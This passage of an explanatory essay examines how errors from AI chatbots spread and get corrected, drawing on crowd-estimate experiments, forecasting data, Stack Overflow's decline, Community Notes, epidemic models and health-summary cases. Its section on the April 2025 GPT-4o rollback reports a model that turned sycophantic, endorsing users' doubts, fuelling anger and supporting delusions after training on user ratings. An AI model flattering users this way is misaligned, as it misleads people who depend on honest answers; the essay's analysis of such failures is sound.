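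Most of the software for the new experiment exists. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a school study in which a hidden program rewrote some chatbot replies to be fluent but wrong. The number of errors in that study varied with how each pupil had set up the chatbot, so the new experiment would need a fixed list of errors.

Before the lessons, teachers would take a quiz that mixed the ten questions with many others, so the researchers could see which wrong answers the teachers already believed. Some of the 60 wrong answers should be common misconceptions, and others inventions that hardly anyone would believe. The researchers would record which errors pupils questioned, which the teacher marked as wrong, and whether the teacher corrected them for one pupil or for everyone. A month later, they would test what pupils still believed. Repeating the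 experiment with pupils who compare answers before handing in their essays would show how much of any difference comes from comparison.

The effective sample is smaller than the number of pupils, because a teacher who explains a mistake to the whole class changes 30 pupils' answers at once. If the correlation between classmates' results were 0.2, then by the formula for effective numbers each class would count as only 4.4 independent pupils, and each group of 900 pupils as about 130. The researchers would also have to tell teachers and parents that some answers would be wrong, which could make teachers more alert than usual. They should choose harmless facts and correct every error afterwards.

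If pupils in the classes with shared errors kept more of the wrong answers after a month than pupils in the classes with scattered errors, shared errors would be harder to correct under these conditions. The opposite result would mean that scattered errors were harder to correct. If the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers compared classes whose teachers had given the same quiz answers, the teacher's beliefs would matter more than how many pupils had received the error.

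## How groups and online communities catch errors

When people in a group share their estimates, they may spot each other's mistakes or copy them. Sharing can also make their answers more alike, which leaves less disagreement to prompt a check. Experiments on crowds have reached different conclusions about whether sharing estimates helps or hurts a group.

### Crowds whose members see each other's estimates

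In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students were divided into groups of 12, but each sat alone at a computer and answered each question five times. Between attempts they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. They earned money for answers close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to conform.

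When students saw other people's estimates, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, so the range became a worse guide for anyone who asked the group for advice.

A simple identity relates the accuracy of a group to the accuracy of its members:

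squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose a village church dates from 1900, and three people guess 1880, 1900 and 1950. Their average guess is 1910, which has a squared error of 100. The three guesses have an average squared error of about 967 and a variance of about 867. If all three people adopt the average, their average squared error falls to 100 and the variance falls to zero. They are more accurate on average, but the person who was right has given up the correct date, and nobody disagrees any more.

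The Zurich students' answers changed in much the same way. The group's error stayed roughly the same while the variance of the answers fell, so the average student's answer must have become more accurate. Farrell reanalyzed the data and confirmed this.

In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, then revised their answers twice. Some were in decentralised networks of 40 people, where everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw those neighbours' average estimate. Others were in centralised networks, where one randomly chosen person had many more connections than anyone else. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

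| Group | Change in the error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| Decentralised network | 10% lower |
| Centralised, when the central person's first estimate pulled towards the truth | 43% lower |
| Centralised, when it pulled away from the truth | 19% higher |
| Control | No significant change |

The decentralised groups improved even though the spread of their answers shrank by 43%. A common model of social influence suggests why. Each person's new estimate is:

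α × own estimate + (1 − α) × neighbours' average

People with a high α change their minds less, so they have more influence on where the group ends up. In the experiment, participants whose first estimates were more accurate made smaller revisions, which moved the decentralised groups towards the truth. In the centralised networks, the central person's estimate had far more effect than these differences in revision.

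The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, answers converged and individuals improved. The Zurich groups had no central member either, and Becker and colleagues argue from simulations that there were too few of these groups to reveal a small improvement in the average. Lorenz and colleagues did see a slight one. In a follow-up to the 2017 experiment, on financial forecasting, individuals improved but the group average did not, so the group-level benefit may depend on the task.

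The effect of social influence also depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and found that concentrated influence tended to help on questions where a few people made enormous overestimates. Those guesses distort a simple average, but a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one. For example, the Zurich students' first guesses at Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, although the median guess was 130 and the true figure was 184. On questions without such extreme guesses, groups did better when influence was spread evenly.

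### A crowd with one adviser

A population that consults a single AI system resembles a centralised network with the AI at its centre. Almaatouq and colleagues describe such a group with one number, ω, which is 0 if everyone has equal influence and 1 if the centre decides alone:

group estimate = ω × centre's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of everyone's first estimates

Suppose 1,000 people independently guess the date of the church and are typically off by 10 years. Each then asks an AI system, whose answers are also typically off by 10 years, and moves their guess a third of the way towards its answer.

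| Situation | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks the AI | 10 years | 0.3 years |
| The AI gives everyone the same wrong date | 7.5 years | 3.3 years |
| The AI's errors are independent for each person | 7.5 years | 0.2 years |

Each person gains just as much from the AI whether its errors are shared or scattered, because combining two independent guesses is usually more accurate than using one. But shared errors make the group's average about ten times worse, while scattered errors slightly improve it. Someone who tested the AI only on their own guesses would not discover this difference.

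An AI system is often much more accurate than a randomly chosen participant in the experiment, and when it is, the whole group may benefit from following it. But unlike the central person, who could revise their estimate after seeing other participants' estimates, a chatbot normally gives its next user the same kind of answer regardless of what earlier users thought of it.

### Whether AI errors have reached human forecasters

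Forecasting websites record what people believed before and after chatbots became available. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* uses records from Metaculus, where people estimate the probability of future events, to look for signs that forecasters have picked up AI models' mistakes.

The study first measured how similar the models' mistakes were. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs and averaged 0.77. Excluding the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average.

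Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the earlier formula for effective numbers. The study's figure of 1.3 is the value the formula approaches as the number of models grows.

But this correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because errors on the same event depend on the same outcome. If two forecasters both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and it does, both are off by 0.5 in the same direction, although neither made a mistake. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common mistake. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models from different companies often chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions.

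The study then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each one, it compared the last community forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023, using this equation:

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The β₁ term accounts for people moving towards the truth as news arrived, and β₂ measures any further movement towards the models' forecasts. The community's forecasts moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20, but movement towards the truth explained nearly all of this. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, which means a further movement of about 2% of the distance to the models' forecast, and was not statistically significant.

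That does not rule out an influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and the 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073. The study suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it, but its standard error implies that about 1,300 would be needed for an 80% chance. Also, few forecasters can have been relying on ChatGPT as early as February 2023, and the three models that supplied the forecasts did not yet exist.

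Finally, the study compared the models' biases with people's on five topics. The table shows how much each group overestimated the chance of events, in percentage points. Negative numbers are underestimates.

| Topic | Models | People, before ChatGPT | People, after ChatGPT | Questions after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 | 8 |
| Society | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 15 |
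| Health | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 | 6 |
| Economics | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 | 19 |

The correlation across topics between people's biases and the models' was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 afterwards. If people had been copying the models, it should have risen. The study concludes that the models learned biases people already had, which would make these biases a kind of inherited misconception. A forecaster who expects too much of new technology may then get the same overestimate when asking a model for a second opinion.

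But five topics are too few to establish this, and the change in the correlation was not statistically significant. Some of the early resemblance could also be due to judging people and models against the same outcomes. If several technologies unexpectedly failed, both would look too optimistic.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had good reason not to defer to AI. The models are now old, and people may defer more readily to a chatbot on subjects they know little about.

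### Corrections that stay on the page

A correction can help people who never took part in the discussion if it stays where they will read it. Every Wikipedia article has a Talk page, where editors discuss what the article should say. DiResta explains in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that someone who finds an error can present evidence there, argue with human editors and appeal their decision. Wikipedia also publishes its rules on sources and labels articles with weak sourcing or disputed neutrality.

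When a user tells a chatbot that it is wrong, it may correct itself, but the correction normally stays in that conversation, so the next person who asks may get the original error.

Suppose each reader of a Wikipedia page has a 0.5% chance of noticing an error and permanently fixing it. On average, 199 people will read the error before someone fixes it, however many people read the page later. If a chatbot instead gives the same error privately to 100,000 people and 0.5% of them notice, 99,500 remain misled.

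A public page also makes error reports easy to match, because everyone who reports a sentence has seen the same text. An editor can check a complaint by reading what the reader saw, but a teacher who repeats a pupil's question to a chatbot may get a different answer.

Errors on a public page get corrected only if people who know better read it. Errors in the Scots-language Wikipedia survived because it had so few visitors. Editors who believe a popular myth may also undo an edit that corrects it. If one reader in 20,000 recognises the myth and manages to remove it, about 20,000 people will read it before it is removed.

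### Fewer questions in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask questions and other users answer them, vote on the answers and point out mistakes. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets a faster answer, but no one else sees it.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by comparing it with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The comparison removes the effects of events that changed activity on all the sites, such as holidays.

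In one study, the number of questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's launch. The researchers consider this a minimum, since ChatGPT probably drew some users from those sites too. Votes on posts hardly changed, so the decline was not limited to bad questions. It was largest for posts about the most widely used programming languages.

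The decline has since become far steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, both give monthly counts from the company's public database. Their figures for some months differ, so these are approximate:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,000 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,000 |
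| December 2024 | 18,000 |
| December 2025 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| September 2026 | 970 |

AI does not explain the whole decline, because the monthly number had almost halved before ChatGPT appeared. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a 2023 moderator strike and later changes to the site's rules on AI content may also have affected the numbers. PPC Land mentions long-standing complaints about hostile moderation.

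Common questions seem to have disappeared first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes Sharma and Li's analysis of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. A chatbot's shared error would mislead the most programmers on common questions. But Stack Overflow's users are also most likely to have answered those questions already, so a programmer who doubts a chatbot can often still find an older discussion.

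Some of the people best able to spot mistakes may also be leaving online communities. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), a University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were leaving disproportionately. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found a more even decline in the first six months, when both experts and fairly inexperienced users posted significantly less.

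Stack Overflow disputes reports of its demise. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a senior executive who argues that the site's knowledge has not disappeared, but that people now reach it differently. The archive still has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But new software needs new discussions, and PPC Land notes that the latest entries increasingly describe older tools.

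A study summarised in Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025) found no similar decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. The researchers, Burtch, Lee and Chen, suggest that social ties between members may protect a community. None of these studies counted the errors users caught, so the fall in questions shows fewer opportunities for public correction but doesn't show how many mistakes now go uncorrected.

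### An encyclopedia written by AI

Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-generated encyclopedia, publishes its pages but handles corrections privately. DiResta writes that it launched with 855,279 articles but no human editors or Talk pages. Readers who found a mistake could only send a suggestion to the chatbot.

DiResta, who had worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found several false statements in Grokipedia's article about her. Two of them were that the observatory's team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election and that it had been involved in Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop. DiResta says the second claim didn't appear even in the written testimony to Congress that repeated the first. She reported the errors, and Grokipedia fixed them about two weeks later.

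This is one person's experience from the site's first weeks, and DiResta was unusually well placed to notice these errors. But it illustrates an advantage of public pages, even AI-written ones. If a chatbot had made the same claims in private conversations, DiResta might never have known. Once the page was fixed, every later reader saw the new version. Readers could not see a discussion of the evidence, though, so anyone who had read the old claim elsewhere would find no explanation of why it was wrong.

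DiResta also cites an analysis by Triedman and Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, which found that Grokipedia had copied or lightly paraphrased most of its content from Wikipedia. A copy can preserve a mistake after Wikipedia's editors have corrected the original. When both encyclopedias contain the same error, readers who compare them may take their agreement as confirmation.

### Notes that need agreement from opposing sides

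On the social network X, users can propose a Community Note that corrects a post or adds context, and other users rate it. DiResta explains that X shows the note only if contributors with different perspectives agree on it, so one political side can't get a note published by outvoting the other.

The following invented example simplifies the idea. Two groups of 50 raters usually disagree with each other.

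| Note | Group A finds it helpful | Group B finds it helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| Second note | 28 | 27 | 55 |

A simple vote would favour the first note, but a system based on agreement between the groups would favour the second, because more than half of each group found it helpful. As with independent voters, agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence than agreement between people who think alike.

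This method needs a large audience. Suppose a note needs ratings from at least five people on each side, and one viewer in 1,000 rates it. A post with an evenly divided audience would need about 10,000 views to get enough raters. If 90% of the audience were on one side, the post would need about 50,000 views to get five raters from the other.

A scattered error in a private chat has one viewer, so a note about it could never receive enough ratings. A shared error could reach enough people, but they would see it in separate conversations, with no common post to attach a note to. Users could rate a note about either kind if someone posted the answer publicly and it attracted enough attention. A note about a shared error would also help people who had received the same answer in private, if they saw it.

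A large audience is not enough to correct an error that people on both sides believe. If most raters think that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis, they may reject a note that says otherwise. When only one side believes an error, that side may refuse to rate the correction as helpful.

AI could make agreement between the two sides less informative. DiResta reports that language models can now write notes well, while people still decide which notes appear. But if raters on both sides check a note with the same chatbot, they may agree because it gave them the same wrong answer.

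## How errors spread between people and how they are fixed at the source

People who get a wrong answer from a chatbot may repeat it to friends, post it online or put it in an essay. Anyone they convince then believes the error without having asked the chatbot. Researchers have used mathematical models of epidemics to estimate how far a false claim can spread and how many people need a correction before it stops spreading.

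### The epidemic model of a false belief

The basic model of how a disease spreads divides people into those who could catch it (susceptible), those who can pass it on (infected), and those who are immune (recovered). *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) explains how researchers apply this model to false stories. Susceptible people haven't accepted the story, infected people believe and repeat it, and people recover when a correction persuades them or they lose interest.

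Let s be the share of the population that is susceptible and b the share that believes the claim. Each believer would convince β people a day if everyone else were susceptible, and a fraction γ of believers give up the claim each day. As shares of the population:

new believers per day = βsb

believers who recover per day = γb

The reproduction number, R = β/γ, is the average number of people one believer convinces when everyone else is susceptible. If believers convince someone every five days and hold the belief for ten days on average, R is 2. One believer convinces two people, those two convince four, and the claim keeps spreading until too few susceptible people remain.

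The number of believers grows only while R × s is above 1. Suppose a share p of the population rejects the claim from the start, perhaps because they have read a correction. Each believer then convinces only R(1 − p) people. The claim dies out if that number is below 1, which means that p must be greater than:

1 − 1/R

If R is 2, the claim stops spreading once more than 50% of people are protected. If R is 4, more than 75% must be protected. Public health officials use the same calculation to decide how many people to vaccinate. The result is encouraging for fact-checkers because they can stop a claim without reaching everyone.

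### An AI system as a constant source

Epidemiologists distinguish common-source outbreaks, in which people catch a disease from the same place, from person-to-person outbreaks, in which they catch it from each other. When a contaminated pump gives a neighbourhood cholera, closing the pump protects everyone who drinks from it. Measles passes between people, so it has no shared source to shut off. Many outbreaks combine the two. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* describes diseases that enter a population from outside and then pass along short chains of people before dying out.

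A chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong answer resembles the pump, and its users can also pass the answer on. Suppose it misleads a fraction a of the susceptible people each day. The equation for new believers then has a second term:

new believers per day = βsb + as

If nobody believes the claim yet, b is zero, and only the chatbot can create new believers. It does so as long as any susceptible people remain, so protecting even 99% of the population can't keep the number of believers at zero. The threshold of 1 − 1/R therefore no longer exists.

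Suppose R is 2 in a population of one million, and 60% of people already know that the claim is false. A believer would convince only 0.8 people on average, so a claim that started with one person would die out. But if a chatbot misleads one in 1,000 of the unprotected people each day, it creates 400 believers on the first day. In this model, all 400,000 unprotected people will believe the claim at some point, however slowly the chatbot misleads them. The corrections still protect the other 600,000.

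Models of real diseases have the same property. Tchoumi, Rwezaura and colleagues explain in *Impact of Infective Immigrants on COVID-19 Dynamics* (2022) that a country with a steady inflow of infected travellers can eliminate the disease only by stopping the inflow. In an example from *The ecological dynamics of the coronavirus epidemics during transmission from outside sources* (Engen, Tian and colleagues, 2021), R is 0.96, low enough for an outbreak to die out by itself. But if ten infected people arrive each day, the country will have on average about 3,500 infectious people at any time.

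*Competing Social Contagions with Opinion Dependent Infectivity* (2024) reports a similar result for information. In its model, a true claim competes with a false one, and an outside source, such as a network of bots, steadily recruits people to spread the false one. The false claim can take over, and even when the true claim wins, a small part of the population keeps spreading the false one.

A constant source is a problem mainly for shared errors. A scattered error has none, because the AI gives it to one person and something else to the next. It can spread only from person to person, so the ordinary threshold applies. But the AI keeps producing new scattered errors, and people protected against one may have no protection against the next.

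### Fixing the AI or stopping the repetition

When a false claim has a constant source, the better remedy may be to fix the source, or it may be to discourage people from repeating the claim. *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* (Mummah, Hoff and colleagues, 2020) shows when each is better for diseases that people catch from animals but don't easily pass to each other. Its formulas also work for a chatbot that misleads λ people a month, each of whom convinces R others on average, with R below 1.

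The people whom the chatbot misleads convince R others each, those convince R² between them, and so on. The series 1 + R + R² + … adds up to 1/(1 − R), so the total number of new believers per month is:

λ / (1 − R)

A share R of them got the claim from another person and the rest got it from the chatbot. The next table uses invented values of R to compare two measures when the chatbot misleads 100 people a month.

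| R | New believers per month | If the chatbot misleads half as many | If people convince half as many others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.67 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 500 | 182 |

Halving the chatbot's errors is better than halving repetition when R is below two-thirds, and worse when R is above it. People ask chatbots many questions that they never discuss with anyone, such as how to read their own test results, so R is probably low for much of what chatbots get wrong, which favours fixing the source. Fixing the source completely is better than any partial reduction in repetition as long as R is below 1, because no new chains begin.

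If R is above 1, correcting the chatbot can't end the belief, because people keep spreading it to each other. For example, the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis spread long before chatbots existed, and people would still hear it from their parents even if every AI company corrected its chatbots.

### Where beliefs differ from infections

Beliefs don't spread exactly like diseases. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticises the basic model for predicting that a claim will reach nearly everyone once R is above 1, even though false claims often spread slowly and reach only some people. The prediction is less extreme when R is only just above 1. The model's equations imply that about 31% of people will eventually believe a claim with an R of 1.2, compared with 80% if R is 2. But the model also assumes that everyone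 is equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas a rumour may never leave one circle of friends.

One contact can be enough to catch a virus, but people may want to hear a claim from several friends before they accept it. *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (2024) therefore assumes that people become misinformed only after a minimum number of their friends are. In the model, fewer people become misinformed when that minimum is higher.

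Shared errors spread more easily than scattered ones when people accept a claim only after more than one friend believes it. Suppose each person has ten friends and accepts a claim once two of them believe it. If a chatbot has given the same wrong answer to a random 20% of the population, about 62% of people have at least two friends who believe it. If it has given each of those users a different wrong answer, hardly anyone hears the same one twice, so the errors don't spread.

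People also judge what they hear, and some choose not to repeat it. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* describes a more elaborate model that treats these skeptics as a separate group. The number of skeptics depends on the claim. Most listeners would reject the idea that humans have three lungs, so its R is close to zero even if a chatbot tells a million people. The knuckle-cracking myth has a higher R because most people find it plausible. Since every listener is a possible checker, the view that correction depends on whether the checker makes the same mistake applies to everyone who hears an error.

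Finally, researchers usually fit these models to data on what people share. *Integrating Persuasion Theory* counts people as recovered when they stop sharing false claims. But someone can stop posting about a claim and still believe it, and others share claims they don't believe, for example to mock them. A model could therefore predict posts accurately and still be wrong about beliefs.

The result about constant sources requires only that an AI system can mislead someone without help from other people, and that it keeps doing so.

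### How a stray error became common

A scattered error that reaches one person ends with that person unless they repeat it. Repeating it misleads more people but also makes the error easier to find, because it may reach somebody who knows better and a checker may start to receive matching reports.

This happened with "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory method. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s printed in columns. When someone digitised them, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase turned up in the English text of two Iranian papers. The likely cause was a separate translation mistake, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron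 microscopy is a real method.

The phrase became more common in the 2020s. Snoswell and colleagues had language models continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers think GPT-3 most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the phrase. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

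A few accidents had become an error that several companies' models could give any user. But the test doesn't show how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from AI. Some authors may have copied it from earlier papers or made the same translation mistake. A model that completes a snippet of the original text with the phrase may also seldom produce it in ordinary use.

The first person known to have objected was a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the chemist commented on the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. That was about five years after it appeared in the first Iranian paper. The chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov searched Google Scholar for the phrase, found several more papers containing it and flagged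 some of them. He also suggested that the phrase came from a badly digitised two-column article.

One search was enough to match the cases because the papers were public and contained the same strange wording. A wrong date given in private chats would be harder to trace because outsiders couldn't search the chats and the wording wouldn't stand out.

Correcting the papers was slow and uneven. One journal retracted a paper over objections. The publisher Elsevier first defended the phrase and later issued a correction. The models are harder to correct. Snoswell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't see most companies' training data, and few could afford to search it. A company could delete every page containing the phrase, but that would also delete the articles that explain why it is nonsense.

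### What a correction leaves behind

Even a correction that reaches the misinformed person may not fully undo the error. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a classic experiment, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a cupboard containing paint and gas cylinders. They later read that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire.

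In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies of this effect, with 6,527 participants, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections did not, on average, entirely remove the influence of false information. The remaining influence was small, a correlation of 0.05, and barely statistically significant. Corrections therefore mostly work, at least in experiments where everyone reads them.

Corrections worked less well when people had encountered the false claim several times, when time had passed before the correction, or when the claim came from a source they trusted. The first condition applies when someone hears a shared error from a chatbot and again from friends, and the second applies when a charity takes months to get an error corrected. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. This suggests that a chatbot's own correction might persuade its users more than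 a fact-checker's article, although the meta-analysis was not about chatbots.

Prebunking warns people before they meet a false claim. In the epidemic model it works like a vaccine, moving people out of the susceptible group. A warning can refute a specific claim or teach people to recognise a misleading technique. Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the second approach in 2022 with short videos about manipulation techniques. When they ran the videos as adverts on YouTube, viewers became about 5% better on average at recognising the techniques.

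People can refute a specific claim in advance only if they know what it will be. That is possible for inherited misconceptions and other repeated errors, but not for a scattered error that hasn't been made yet. Teaching people to recognize misleading techniques doesn't require knowing the claim, but the videos covered tricks such as emotional language and false choices, which a chatbot doesn't use when it invents a catalogue number. The nearest equivalent is a warning about the kind of error, like the Red Cross archive's notice that chatbots make up references.

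### The GPT-4o rollback

A company has to change its AI system to stop it from misleading more people, because corrections and prebunking leave the system unchanged. OpenAI made such a change within days in April 2025.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

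Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

After the release, users complained widely. OpenAI monitored their feedback and its own data, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback ended about five days after the release began.

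OpenAI initially said that several changes, each of which had looked useful, had together caused the problem. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably encouraged flattery and weakened the main signal that had been limiting it. The model's memory of the user sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a release.

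In this case, ChatGPT gave users different answers because it agreed with whatever each person already thought. It might tell one user that a business plan was brilliant and another that quitting their medication was brave. A fact-checker would have needed to correct each answer separately, but they all had the same cause, so restoring the old model stopped them all at once. A company can therefore fix scattered errors together at their source if they come from a recent change it can undo.

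Users could also recognise the problem without comparing facts, because the answers they got had the same tone. They could compare that tone with how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. Users can't make that comparison when an error has been in a chatbot since its release.

OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The longer one doesn't mention any message to the people whose plans or beliefs the model had praised. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, so someone who didn't follow technology news may never have learned that ChatGPT's encouragement that weekend was a fault.

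### Google's health summaries

Google took much longer to act on its misleading liver summaries. British Liver Trust (2026) says it found the problem in early 2025, before The Guardian's journalists made it widely known in January 2026.

The charity explained the errors in *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a Patient Information Forum report that health organisations wrote that May. The first summary the charity saw gave ranges that were accurate only for adult men. Its sources were three American websites and one Indian one, and both countries use different standards from Britain's. The charity warned that a result could differ from the normal range by up to a factor of ten. The summary also didn't mention that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, or that 20% of people with abnormal results have a healthy liver.

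The same report includes a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Many of them need such foods to keep up their weight, and those who lose too much may be unable to have treatment. The charities presented the report to Google in July 2025, according to Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, and later worked with the Guardian on its investigation.

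Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) described the Guardian's first findings on 5 January, including the advice on pancreatic cancer. By 11 January, Google had removed the liver summaries for two search phrases. Two days later, Gizmodo tried both phrases and found only excerpts from ordinary web pages. The removal came about a year after the charity's discovery and six months after the presentation to Google, but only about a week after the first newspaper reports. Google told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals, so we can't be sure that the publicity caused this one.

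The fix was narrow, and the Guardian's journalists found that reworded searches such as "lft reference range" still produced a summary. *AI-generated health summaries removed*, from the diabetes charity DRWF, adds that Google also left up summaries on cancer and mental health that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust objected that Google could switch off the summary for one search at a time without dealing with the wider problem.

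People can ask about liver tests in hundreds of ways, and each may lead to the same misleading ranges, so removing two search phrases doesn't remove the error. In the formula for new believers, it lowers the value of *a*, perhaps by a lot if most people use those phrases, but not to zero. OpenAI could restore an earlier model that behaved better, but Google had no earlier set of summaries to restore. It would have had to change how its system chooses and combines sources, or stop summarising health searches.

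The liver summaries may also have been less uniform than they appear. The charities' 2025 report says that it is virtually impossible to get the same answer twice, even with identical wording. Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* describes a charity's search for symptoms and tests for vaginal cancer. The summary wrongly listed a Pap test, which screens for changes in the cervix, and repeated searches gave different summaries from different sources. Still, people found the liver summary misleading both in early 2025 and around the end of the year. The numbers may have changed, but the summary still lacked context, and that omission could harm patients.

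Outsiders can sometimes fix an error at its source, because AI Overviews draw on web pages. The MS Society found a summary that wrongly described secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as a stage that follows the primary progressive form, when they are separate diagnoses. The charity published a page that answered the question directly, and the summary became correct. Full Fact's articles seem to have improved some chatbots' answers in a similar way. But the MS Society found its error by chance, and the 2025 report warns that charities don't have the resources to keep searching for such mistakes. The method also doesn't work for scattered errors, because nobody knows which questions to answer.

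### The people who had already read the wrong answer

Google removed the liver summaries, but nobody appears to have told the people who had already read them. A Patient Information Forum survey found that more than two in ten health organisations had warned their users about likely mistakes in AI health information, and nearly one in ten had evidence that such mistakes had affected someone. But a person who relied on Google to explain a blood test might not be in touch with such an organisation.

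*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it can be to help even one known victim. A 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors treated him for days before learning that he had consulted ChatGPT. They could never retrieve the conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

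When a medicine harms people, doctors file reports, which accumulate in a public record until someone sees a pattern that no single doctor could. DeVerna and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which users have a right to their own health conversations, somebody collects and investigates reports of harm, and companies disclose the problems they find themselves. They also note that when a company changes how its model answers, the change applies to every query at once. Fixing the model can therefore be quicker than finding the people it misled.

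Courts can force a company to fix errors at the source. DeVerna and colleagues cite a Munich court that barred Google in May 2026 from repeating untrue statements about certain publishers in its AI Overviews. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and did not accept that a warning to check them removed Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and disputed, and it concerns harm to reputations, which gives victims a reason to sue. A patient who misreads a blood test may never learn that they had grounds to sue. British health charities are instead asking the government for rules. In November 2026 the British Liver Trust, now called Liver UK (2026), joined an open letter asking for safety standards for AI health information and monitoring of its effects on patients.

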